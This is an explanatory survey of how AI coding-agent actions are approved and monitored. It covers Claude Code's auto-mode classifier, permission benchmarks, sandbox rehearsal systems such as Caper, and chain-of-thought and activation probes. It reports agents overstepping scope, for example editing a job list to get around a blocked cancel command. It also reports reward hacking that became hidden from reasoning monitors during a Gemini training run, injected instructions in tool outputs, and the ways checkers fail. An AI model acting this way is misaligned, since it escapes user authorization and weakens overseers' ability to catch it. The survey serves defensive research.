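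Some advance approvals are so broad that the classifier would never receive the most dangerous commands. A user who always allows Python, for example, has in effect allowed any program. According to Anthropic, nearly half of active command-line users had a rule this broad in June 2026. Auto mode suspends such rules while it is on.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage rereads the same input, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

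| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks, 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first has flagged, so it can overturn a block but never add one. It removed about 95% of the false blocks but more than doubled the misses. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

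### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It also reads the project's standing instructions, a file called CLAUDE.md, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs.

Anthropic withholds the explanations because an agent could argue its way past the check, for instance by writing that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier. It withholds the outputs because attackers can plant instructions in web pages and files. A separate program scans the outputs for such attacks and warns the agent if it finds any.

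These choices protect the classifier's judgement but remove facts it may need. A command to cancel job abc123 contains only the job's identifier. The job's owner usually appears in the output of an earlier query, so the classifier can't determine whose job it is or whether the agent made up the identifier. Anthropic accepts this limitation. When its engineers added both the explanations and the outputs, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. They suspect that longer transcripts are harder to read and give the agent's framing more influence. But they report no test that added only the outputs, so it is unclear whether the outputs contributed to the worse performance.

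The engineers also tried removing the user's messages. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for, because the classifier relies mainly on these messages for its norms. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode by instructing an agent to propose particular calls. The classifier allowed some calls and blocked others when the instruction was in the system prompt, which the developer normally writes, but auto mode allowed every call when the instruction was in the user's message.

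### Two very different miss rates

The 17% figure is about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 8% and 30%. The set also includes only actions that an employee rejected or a later review flagged, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

Most of the misses were the errors about consent mentioned earlier. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared repository. Approving one force-push also doesn't give permission for the next. Anthropic's engineers tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix they found did more harm than good.

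*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test, run in April 2026, which found a miss rate of 81%. The benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, delete stored files or delete old branches. Some requests name a single target, while others give only a loose description such as "the stale jobs". An answer key lists the permitted targets, which often closely resemble forbidden ones. In one task, the agent may cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but not `job-dev-4812-s`.

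The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond the answer key's limits. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 actions that the key permitted (20%). A language model judged each action against the key, and a human annotator agreed with the model on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

Part of the gap comes from the exemption for file edits. The agent made 93 of its changes by editing files in the project folder, and 51 of these edits were out of scope. The benchmark kept its lists of jobs and stored files in that folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it deleted the job's entry from the list. The classifier blocked a command to cancel one forbidden job, but it never received an edit with the same effect.

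This set-up is somewhat artificial, since a real cluster seldom keeps its job list in a project file. But many teams keep the configuration of live systems in their project files, where an edit can have serious consequences. The exemption was still in place in version 2.1.288, according to *Shall We Approve?* (2026). However, auto mode doesn't automatically approve writes to certain protected paths, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains.

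File edits explain only part of the gap. Among the 160 actions that the classifier reviewed, it missed 64 of 91 out-of-scope actions (70%) and blocked 22 of 69 permitted ones (32%). This is no better than blocking at random, since it blocked only 30% of the out-of-scope actions. Even if the classifier had reviewed all the edits and caught every bad one, the overall miss rate would have been 45%.

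The choice of cases accounts for much of the rest. Anthropic's set consists of actions that a person had recognized as overstepping. Many of AmPermBench's forbidden actions look routine and differ from permitted ones only in the target's owner or environment. The miss rate fell from 94% when the request named a single target to 78% when it covered a wide range, although differences between the four kinds of task explain part of that trend. On production systems, the classifier blocked more permitted and forbidden actions alike, so misses fell from 88% to 75% while false blocks rose from 9% to 35%. Ji and colleagues conclude that it reacts to the size and stakes of an operation and doesn't verify that the user permitted the particular target. It often couldn't verify this, because the necessary facts were in outputs it doesn't receive.

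Sharma and colleagues measured how much unnecessary power auto mode leaves an agent. For 97 office tasks from AgentDojo, they generated calls that the task didn't need and weighted each by its potential harm, from 1 for an unneeded read to 27 for an irreversible payment. Auto mode allowed 30% of the weighted total, while four research systems allowed between 8% and 13%. But it refused at most 2.5% of the calls that the agent was entitled to make for the tasks, and reduced task completion by only 3.4 percentage points. Auto mode is meant to block dangerous actions, not every unnecessary one, so the comparison holds it to a stricter standard than it was built for.

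### Adding facts about the repository

Over the summer of 2026, Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Apollo Research, an outside firm, had inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions and shared the ones that succeeded. In response, Anthropic's engineers gave the classifier the repository's visibility (public or private), the state of its version control, and explicit rules about where sensitive data may go.

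Each addition settles cases that can't be decided from the command's text alone. The same command that routinely sends code to a company's private repository would leak it if the repository were public. The command `git reset --hard` destroys uncommitted changes, so it is harmless only in a folder that has none. The classifier now receives the repository's current status before it classifies such a command.

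Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic never had access to, the new classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught, so the improvement wasn't limited to the attacks the engineers had studied. If the miss rate on that set also began at 12%, it would have fallen to about 8%. The attacks were deliberately malicious, so the 7% isn't directly comparable with the 17% for overeager actions or the 81% for ambiguous requests. Anthropic also added facts and rules at the same time and didn't report how much each contributed.

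### Rules that nobody had stated

Yang and colleagues separated the two in November 2026. They ran the AmPermBench tasks on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, and recorded every action that reached each product's checker. They could then resubmit the same actions without carrying them out, changing one condition at a time.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorized actions blocked |
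|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

For each product, the two error rates add up to roughly 100%, and statistical tests found no significant evidence that any checker could tell the two kinds of action apart. The samples are small, and the verdicts vary from run to run. When the researchers resubmitted Claude Code's 24 out-of-scope actions twice under the same conditions, the number of misses went from 13 to 10 and then to 16.

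Stronger models didn't solve the problem. With a stronger checker, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's misses fell, but only because of the refusals described earlier. The researchers also built a common checking procedure and ran it with nine models. The best configuration still missed 29% of out-of-scope actions and blocked 30% of authorized ones.

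The explanation is that the checkers lacked information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool output. For example, the answer key might allow only the user's own files, or only files in one component of the software, when the request mentioned no such restriction.

A more intelligent checker can't make up for this. Suppose two developers type the same request to delete the old files for a range of tickets. One wants to delete only their own files, and the other wants to delete the whole team's. The requests, the files and the proposed commands are identical, so a checker has to treat both cases alike. Its two error rates therefore add up to 1, as they would if it blocked at random, and as they roughly did for the three products. Knowing who owns the files doesn't help, because the developers differ only in what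 they want.

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested the agents' own models on 135 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair contain the same request, but a change in one field of the surrounding system's data makes it permitted in one and forbidden in the other. Without authorization context, the models handled both cases correctly in only 5.8% of pairs and carried out both requests in 55%. Siu and colleagues conclude that the software around the model should check authorization.

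### Norms first, then facts

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that stated its scope as conditions, without listing the permitted objects. For example, the agent could delete artifacts only if they were in the development environment, belonged to the user alex and were part of the authentication component. Each product's checker then judged its recorded actions again.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
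|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both error rates fell for all three products, although the drop in Codex's false blocks could be due to chance. A checker that had only become more cautious would have blocked more authorized actions.

The common procedure shows how rules and facts interact. Its basic input was the request and the tool calls. The researchers added the tool outputs, and then the current attributes of each target, such as its owner and status. These are the pooled miss rates for all the models:

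| Information given to the checker | Scope not stated | Scope stated |
|---|---|---|
| Request and tool calls | 58% | 9% |
| Tool outputs added | 62% | 2% |
| Target attributes also added | 59% | 1% |

Without the rules, the extra facts barely changed the overall miss rate, helping some models and hurting others. With both kinds of facts, Claude Sonnet 5's misses fell from 80% to 56%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36% to 53%. The facts reduced false blocks from 25% to 16%. With the rules in place, the same facts eliminated most of the remaining misses.

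Some rules didn't help until the checkers had the facts needed to apply them. When the agent cancelled jobs by identifier, the checkers missed 55% of out-of-scope actions under the original requests and 60% with the scope stated, because they couldn't apply a rule about owners without knowing who owned each job. Adding the tool outputs cut the miss rate to 4%. A designer therefore needs to define the rule first to know which facts matter, but the rule may have no effect until the checkers have those facts.

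This order also explains why added facts helped Anthropic's classifier in the summer. Rules against leaking private code and destroying work already existed or arrived with the facts, so knowing that a repository was public was enough to decide the case. But knowing who owns a file doesn't decide a case without a rule on whether other people's files are off limits.

Even with the scope stated, Codex made another kind of error by approving actions that it had itself rated low on authorization. It rates an action's authorization and its risk separately. In one run, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. It blocked all 46 of these that it also rated high-risk, but it approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 approvals, its stated reasons mentioned that the action was reversible or small in scale.

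### The added rules define the labels

Yang and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in this experiment. They took the scope statements from the answer key, and the same key determines which actions are out of scope. A reader who knew the targets fully and applied the statements perfectly would make no errors. The fall from 67–92% to 8–26% therefore shows that checkers can mostly apply a complete and correct rule. It doesn't show that they have become better at working out what an unclear request permits, or how they would handle an incomplete or wrong rule.

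The circularity also affects the earlier figures. Ji and colleagues say they produced their labels by mechanically applying the limits in each request. If most of those limits were never in the request, many "misses" are approvals that the user's words allowed, and the 81% in April and the 54–93% in November partly measure how much the benchmark's requests left out.

But this doesn't fully justify the checkers' misses. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. By that standard, a vague request to clean up doesn't authorize deleting a colleague's files, so the checker should block the deletion or leave the decision to the user. The misses show that checkers often approve actions when authorization is unclear, like the permissive guard that allows a deletion when its register has no entry.

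The rules had an even larger effect on the agents. Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on each product with the scope stated. No agent proposed an out-of-scope action in these 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, which often failed for unrelated reasons. The agents had evidently been guessing what the user wanted in the original runs. The reruns don't show how well the checkers would have caught violations, because the agents proposed none.

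### Checkers given both the policy and the evidence

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen et al., 2026) tests whether a capable model does well when it receives both the rules and the relevant facts, as it should if missing rules are the main obstacle. Each of the 40 scenarios keeps the operation fixed, such as a particular refund, and varies only the evidence of permission across four cases, two lawful and two forbidden. For example, a refund might be lawful under an active delegation but forbidden after the delegation is withdrawn. A checker that always approves or always blocks gets exactly half the cases right.

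Two of the eight checkers, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, judged all 160 cases correctly. Three others allowed between 6 and 17 of the 80 forbidden operations and rejected between 8 and 15 of the 80 lawful ones. Qwen3Guard allowed 72 of the forbidden operations. It classifies text by whether its content is harmful, and a refund request contains no harmful content whether or not the sender is allowed to make it.

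On 1,215 harder cases taken from real access-control software, Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time, Safeguard 84.2% and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B 69.4%. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal when the policy and evidence are complete, whereas it made no consistent difference in Yang and colleagues' test, where the rules were missing. It is encouraging that the two studies agree, but Jing and colleagues tested single decisions and gave the checker the evidence it needed, while a coding agent's checker has to find the relevant facts in a long session.

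They also found that a high block rate can hide a broken checker. When they asked Qwen3.5-9B for a structured explanation with its verdict, its answer was unusable in at least 117 of 160 cases. The system blocked each of those operations, which looked like good protection. Forcing the output into a fixed format made every answer usable, though some of the judgements were still wrong. Adding a second checker isn't a simple remedy either. On the harder cases, adding Safeguard after Qwen3.5-27B removed one wrong approval but led to the rejection of 171 lawful requests.

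*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) provides further evidence, from other models, that precise rules help. All twelve models tested caught more violations and raised fewer false alarms when the prompt contained examples as well as a definition of each rule. For eleven of them, adding one set of examples reduced the share of violations missed from between 11% and 21% to between 1% and 5%.

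### Where the rules come from

Yang and colleagues could copy their rules from an answer key, but developers have to write their own. Claude Code accepts rules in plain language, and Anthropic ranks them by strength. A "hard deny" rule blocks an action whatever the user says. A "soft deny" rule can be overridden by a listed exception or by a message that describes the exact action. For example, asking Claude to force-push a particular branch permits the force-push, but asking it to "clean up the repo" doesn't.

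The classifier also gets facts from the settings, and uses defaults when nobody fills them in. At first it treats only the working folder and the repository's configured remote copies as trusted, so it may block a routine upload to a company's own storage. Users notice such blocks and can add the missing entry. The default for visibility is more permissive, because the classifier treats a repository as private unless its host and name, or something else it can read, suggest otherwise. It could allow confidential code to be sent to a public repository with an ordinary name without warning anyone.

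Rules can also disappear silently. The classifier enforces an instruction such as "don't push until I review" when a user types it, but Claude Code condenses older messages in a long session and may lose the instruction. A user who writes a new list of soft-deny rules and leaves out the marker for the defaults discards all the built-in ones, including those against force-pushes and production deployments. Anthropic recommends a fixed permission rule for any boundary that has to last, because the software applies it before the classifier runs.

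Claude Code can draft the settings from the project's files and the commands Claude ran in recent sessions. This saves work, but past commands show what an agent has done, which isn't always what the user wanted. People may also be reluctant to decide in advance. In Yan's experiment, participants mostly chose "ask" when they could have set a firm rule. Yang and colleagues suggest that a checker should ask the user when the scope is unclear, but they didn't measure how often that would happen, and too many questions would bring back the fatigue that auto mode was meant to relieve.

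Even with a complete set of rules, the checker must still predict what a command will do. Some of the facts it needs, such as which files a script will delete, may not appear in anything written before the script runs. *Shall We Approve?* therefore bases approval on the effects of a command that has already run in a reversible setting.

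## Running a command in a copy before approving it

A user asks a coding agent to remove the old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. `make clean` runs whatever commands the project's Makefile lists under `clean`. In one workspace, those commands delete a folder of build files, which `make` then recreates, but in another they delete the source code and the repository's history. *Shall We Approve?* uses this example to point out that an approver that reads only the request and the command can't tell a routine cleanup from a destructive one, because the text is identical in both cases.

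The approval system lacks knowledge of dynamics, or how actions change the environment. A shield gets this knowledge from a written model or from many samples, and neither is likely to exist for the scripts in an arbitrary project. But the approval system doesn't need a general model to judge one command in one workspace. It can run the command where the result is reversible and check what changed.

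### Snapshot, run and report

Caper, the system the paper introduces, keeps the agent's workspace in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. Before each shell command, it saves a snapshot of the container. The command then runs with the network disabled, while a tracing program records which files it reads and changes, which processes it starts and which connections it attempts. Caper does not yet show the agent the command's output.

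The raw trace is long and mostly routine. Caper reduces it to a report of lasting file changes, attempted connections, credential reads and output. For small text files, the report includes the changed lines. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the trace. In one test, the agent ran a project script called `check-deps.py`, which sounds like a routine dependency check. The report showed that the script had read a file of credentials and then tried to contact outside servers.

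A language model compares the report with the user's task and decides whether to allow the command. If it allows the command, Caper keeps the container as the command left it and passes the output to the agent. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason. An allowed command therefore runs only once, which avoids the risk that a second run would differ from the one the model judged. The snapshot and tracing add about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one.

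### Results on open and hidden harm

The researchers tested Caper on two benchmarks. *SABER* (2026) places agents in project workspaces and checks afterwards for harm such as a leaked credential or deleted data. On its 682 shell tasks, 6.7% of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six other systems and 19.7% with no approval at all. These rates cover only the tasks that received a verdict under every system. The researchers had corrected errors in the benchmark's scoring, but Caper also had the lowest harm rate under the original scoring, at 9.0% compared with at least 16.0% for the others.

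Caper also reduced the share of these tasks that the agent safely completed, from 57.4% without approval to 48.6%, and the agent more often declined or stopped to ask.

In the second benchmark, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites a file the user didn't mention. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks has a harmless twin with the same request and command but different tool code. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for the other systems. Caper blocked the tool in one of the 102 harmless twins (1.0%).

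Claude Code's auto mode let harm through in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. Replacing its classifier with Caper reduced this to 6.9%. Both versions used the same agent and the same model as judge, so a stronger judge can't explain the improvement. In one case that auto mode allowed, a user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, which also dropped three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then read the migration script, backed up the database and ran only the part the user wanted.

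### Predicted and observed effects

A system can also use a language model to predict what a command would do, without running anything. ToolEmu, a 2024 system for finding risky behaviour in agents, used a language model to make up plausible results for each tool call. *Shall We Approve?* objects that such results reflect what the model predicts a call will do, while the danger here comes from code that does something unexpected.

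To test predictions, the researchers had a model read the command and the files it refers to, up to three levels deep, and forecast the command's effects. They then compared how the same approver performed on the hidden-harm tasks when given each of three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence given to the approver | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the session | 17.6% | 61.8% |
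| Text and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Text and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predictions cut harm to 4 of 102 tasks, compared with 8 for observed effects, but the approver still blocked 63 of the harmless twins. The researchers attribute these blocks to uncertainty. A forecast that a script will only copy three files might be wrong, and a cautious approver blocks the script when it can't rule that out. The same caution prevents harm on dangerous tasks, so the low harm rate reflects caution as well as accurate forecasts. The clearest case is the compiled tools, which the forecasting model couldn't read. The approver blocked all 24 harmless ones, compared with one when it had observed effects.

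An approver still needs good judgement even when it can see a command's effects. With a weaker model as approver, the effects report cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9% but didn't lower the harm rate. Removing the changed lines from the report raised the number of harmful overwrites from 3 to 10, because the approver could then see only that an overwritten file had changed size.

The hidden-harm tasks were also easy in one way because the damage always fell on a file that the request had neither named nor produced. An approver that received only the command and the report did even better, with 1.0% harm and no false blocks. The request matters more in ordinary work, because one user may want to delete a file that another would need.

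### Staged changes and written rules

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* applies the same idea in the file system and leaves the judgement to the agent and the user. Its file system, YoloFS, stores the agent's changes separately from the real files until the user commits them. After each command, the agent receives a list of the changes and can return to an earlier snapshot. The user reviews the remaining changes at the end.

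Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the task. For example, one deployment script copied the source folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took for normal behaviour. The deletion was only staged, so a user who noticed it could have rejected it.

Caper's designers found a similar pattern when they gave an agent YoloFS's change summaries and undo commands. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and only 3 of those ended in harm. Of the 36 runs in which it undid nothing, 33 ended in harm. The overall harm rate of 35.3% includes damage that a user could still have rejected, so it overstates YoloFS's disadvantage. But the results suggest that an agent shouldn't be the only judge of its own commands.

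If an agent has read a password, restoring files can't undo that. YoloFS therefore asks the user before a command opens sensitive files. Caper lets the command read them but withholds the output until the approver has decided.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system and checks the observed actions against a written policy, which tracks sensitive data as it moves between files. For example, the policy lets an agent upload a status report but blocks the same command if the agent has copied a confidential inventory into the report. The system stopped all 344 attacks whose actions it could trace, and wrongly blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Many of the wrongful blocks involved package installations that edited protected files, or searches that opened secret files along with other files.

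Sistla and colleagues refined their policy using recordings from the same benchmarks, so these figures may be too optimistic for new tasks. The figures also exclude attacks that depend on the meaning of a file's contents, such as malicious code in a file that the agent may edit.

### What a trial run can miss

Restoring a snapshot can't reverse anything that has left the container. Caper disables the network for this reason, but a command that needs a remote service then fails, and the report can't show what the command would have done with a connection. Caper's designers suggest allowing access to package registries, because a rollback removes whatever a command downloads. They also suggest a proxy that records other requests and returns placeholder answers. Tether's proxy holds each request until the policy check, then forwards or drops it.

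Some of a command's effects may come after the run in the copy has ended. For example, the command can schedule a job for midnight or install a script that runs at the next commit. The report may show the new file, and Caper's approver has instructions to look for such delayed behaviour, but the harm hasn't happened yet. Malicious code could also detect the tracing and avoid doing harm until the tracing stops. Neither benchmark included an attacker who tried this.

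The copy may also differ from the real system. *SABER* reports that its containers don't fully reproduce cloud permissions, multi-user systems or long-running services. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that leaves the repository's history and installed packages out of its snapshots to save time, so a command that depends on either could behave differently there.

Caper avoids a mismatch as long as the container is the real workspace. But suppose an engineer tests a cleanup script in a container and then runs it on a shared server. If the container has no shared drive, the script has nothing to delete there and the report looks harmless. On the server, the same script could delete a colleague's only copy of a dataset. Caper's reports show when a command timed out or when they omit recorded events, which warns the approver that the evidence is incomplete, but they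 don't show that a drive was missing from the copy.

Even a perfect copy shows only what a command does, so Caper needs a clear statement of what the user has authorized as much as a text-based checker does. This may be one reason it had no advantage over auto mode on the data-destruction tasks in *SABER*, where 14.3% of its runs ended in harm, compared with 13.0% for auto mode. The difference is about one task.

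### Which tasks allow a rehearsal

Builds, tests and code changes suit this approach because files are easy to copy and restore. A database migration suits it too if the agent can work on a copy of the data. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), agents like Codex already run each task in a cloud sandbox with its own snapshot of the files. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends mandatory human approval for deploying software, publishing packages and using credentials, because the consequences can extend beyond the sandbox.

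A system usually can't test a message or payment in a copy, but it can delay one. Chen and colleagues place outgoing messages and service requests in an outbox and release them only after checking the task as a whole. This can catch a message to a team's chat channel that looks harmless but summarizes a log containing a secret key.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions by whether they can be undone. An agent can reverse a file edit or cancel a hotel booking, perhaps for a fee, but it can't recall an email. The system therefore lets the edit and the booking go ahead but holds the email until the rest of the task has succeeded. In 500 trials where the task failed and the email should not have gone out, the system sent none. When the researchers gave the email tool the wrong label, 300 of the 500 emails went out. The protection depends on someone labeling irreversible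 actions correctly in advance, because the system can't detect a wrong label.

Holding an action also reveals less than running it. The agent receives only a notice that the email is in the queue, so it can't use the reply in its next step. *ShellVis* (2026), which presents a tool for previewing what shell scripts do to files, suggests that for other effects the user could type in the reply they expect so that the script can continue. The rest of the preview would then be only as accurate as that guess. In a task with two payments, the second may also fail after the first has gone through.

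Blockchain payments are an exception. According to *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), systems that handle high-value transactions increasingly require a simulation before anyone signs. The simulation can be accurate because the ledger's rules are programs that run equally well on a copy of its current state, although that state may change before the real payment. Nobody has a similar copy of a bank's fraud department or an angry customer, so a preview of an email to that customer can show the address and text but not what the customer will do after reading it.

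## Monitors that read a model's reasoning and activations

When a trial run isn't possible, a monitor can examine the agent instead of the world. If an agent knowingly deletes a colleague's dataset, its computation already contains the facts that make the deletion wrong. A monitor that can read those facts in the agent's written reasoning or activations can use the agent's model of the world instead of needing its own. The approval classifiers described earlier receive neither the reasoning nor the activations.

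### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A reasoning monitor is usually a second language model that reads this text and flags signs of misconduct. For example, before proposing to delete a folder, an agent might write that the folder has a backup, or that it belongs to somebody else but deleting it will close the ticket. The command is the same in both cases, so a monitor that saw only the command could not tell them apart.

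A reasoning monitor uses the agent's explanations as evidence about the agent rather than as reasons to allow its actions, so a false excuse can be a reason for suspicion. This works only if the agent writes down the relevant reasoning and hasn't been trained to leave it out.

OpenAI finds that models' reasoning is generally easy to monitor today but warns that this may not last. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways it could become harder to monitor. Developers might train a model against the monitor, or accidentally let the reasoning influence the grading. Future models might reason more in activations and less in text. Even when developers grade only the final answer, habits the model learns for the answer can spread to its reasoning, because the same network writes both. The paper adds another cause, a reward that doesn't match what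 the designers wanted.

### Measuring what the reasoning reveals

Researchers can't directly compare a model's written reasons with its real ones, so they build situations where they already know part of the answer. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes three kinds of test. An intervention test changes the input, for example by adding a hint, and confirms that the change affects the model's behaviour. It then asks a monitor to detect the influence from the reasoning. A process test uses problems with only a few possible routes to a solution and checks whether the reasoning shows the route. An outcome-property test starts with a known property of the response and asks the monitor to find signs of it in the reasoning.

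*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) scores monitors by multiplying two success rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = (1 - \text{miss rate}) \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate}).$$

A monitor that catches 80% of the influenced answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others scores 0.76. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half the cases at random scores 0.25.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) scores how well a monitor detects a model's use of a hint, allowing for answers the model would have got right without it. If a hint raises the success rate from 40% to 70%, at least $0.30/0.70$, or 43%, of the successes with the hint depended on it. The score is the share of successes with the hint that the monitor attributes to it, divided by 43% and capped at 1. A monitor that attributes 30% of them to the hint scores 0.70. The formula doesn't penalize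 false alarms, so a monitor that attributed every success to the hint would score 1.

These tests have given some reassurance about new designs. DiffusionGemma, a variant of Google's Gemma model that generates text by a different method, was about as easy to monitor as Gemma, even though it wrote shorter reasoning, which would normally make monitoring harder.

Researchers also measure how well a model can control its reasoning on request, for example by leaving out a certain word, since a model with this skill might be able to hide a plan. Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet. But control is a poor proxy for monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two across 12 models and found that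 their relationship depended on the control task and monitoring test used.

### The Gemini training accident

In reinforcement learning, a model sometimes earns its reward through a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Developers call this reward hacking and may penalize it. If the penalty also depends on the model's written reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

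Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the penalty was accidentally applied to the reasoning. According to the passage that Cheng quotes, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent over the run, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. After the developers removed the grader's access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

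Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, from 100 to 126. The reasoning would have mentioned about 89 hacks before the rise and 80 after it, and the number of unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46. A monitor that caught every mention would have reported about 10% fewer hacks. A developer who only counted suspicious words would have seen a 61% improvement, despite the increase in hacking. Google could detect the change because it also examined the solutions.

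*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the accident to explain why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Such a policy is hard to follow perfectly. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the safety research organization Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function while training Claude Mythos, and that similar errors affected two other models. The article also praises OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem.

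OpenAI then found that graders had received the reasoning in some of its own training runs. It found no clear damage to monitorability, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed. So accidental exposure doesn't always do the harm seen in Google's run. The effect probably depends on how often the grader receives the reasoning and how much the reasoning affects the score. But developers and outside reviewers can't assume that the reasoning is still informative just because nobody meant to train it.

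### How a linear probe works

A monitor can use a model's activations instead of relying on what the model writes. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers. These numbers are the activations, and a probe is a small classifier that takes them as input.

The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each number a weight and adds up the results. If $x_j$ is the list for token $j$, $w$ the list of weights and $n$ the number of tokens, the probe's output is

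$$p = \sigma\!\left(b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The constant $b$ shifts the score, and $\sigma$ turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. With $w = (3, -1)$ and $b = -1$, a text whose average activations are $(1, 0.5)$ gets a score of 1.5 and an output of 0.82. A text with averages of $(0.2, 0.8)$ gets a score of −1.2 and an output of 0.23. If the alarm threshold is 0.5, the probe flags only the first text.

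To train the probe, engineers collect texts with a label $\ell_i$ of 1 for the behaviour they want to detect and 0 otherwise. They run each text through the model, store the activations and choose $w$ and $b$ to minimize

$$-\sum_i \big[\ell_i \log p_i + (1-\ell_i)\log(1-p_i)\big].$$

This loss is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The language model itself doesn't change.

A probe needs little extra computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as classifiers based on language models. However, only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so a company that uses an agent through a provider's interface can't add its own probe. Engineers also have to train a new probe for each model, because activations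 have different meanings in different networks.

### Harm hidden in long inputs

Kramár and colleagues built their probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cybersecurity experts had labelled the short attack prompts. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short inputs, because training on inputs of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on both short and long inputs.

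| Classifier | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring token | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Best ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
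| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

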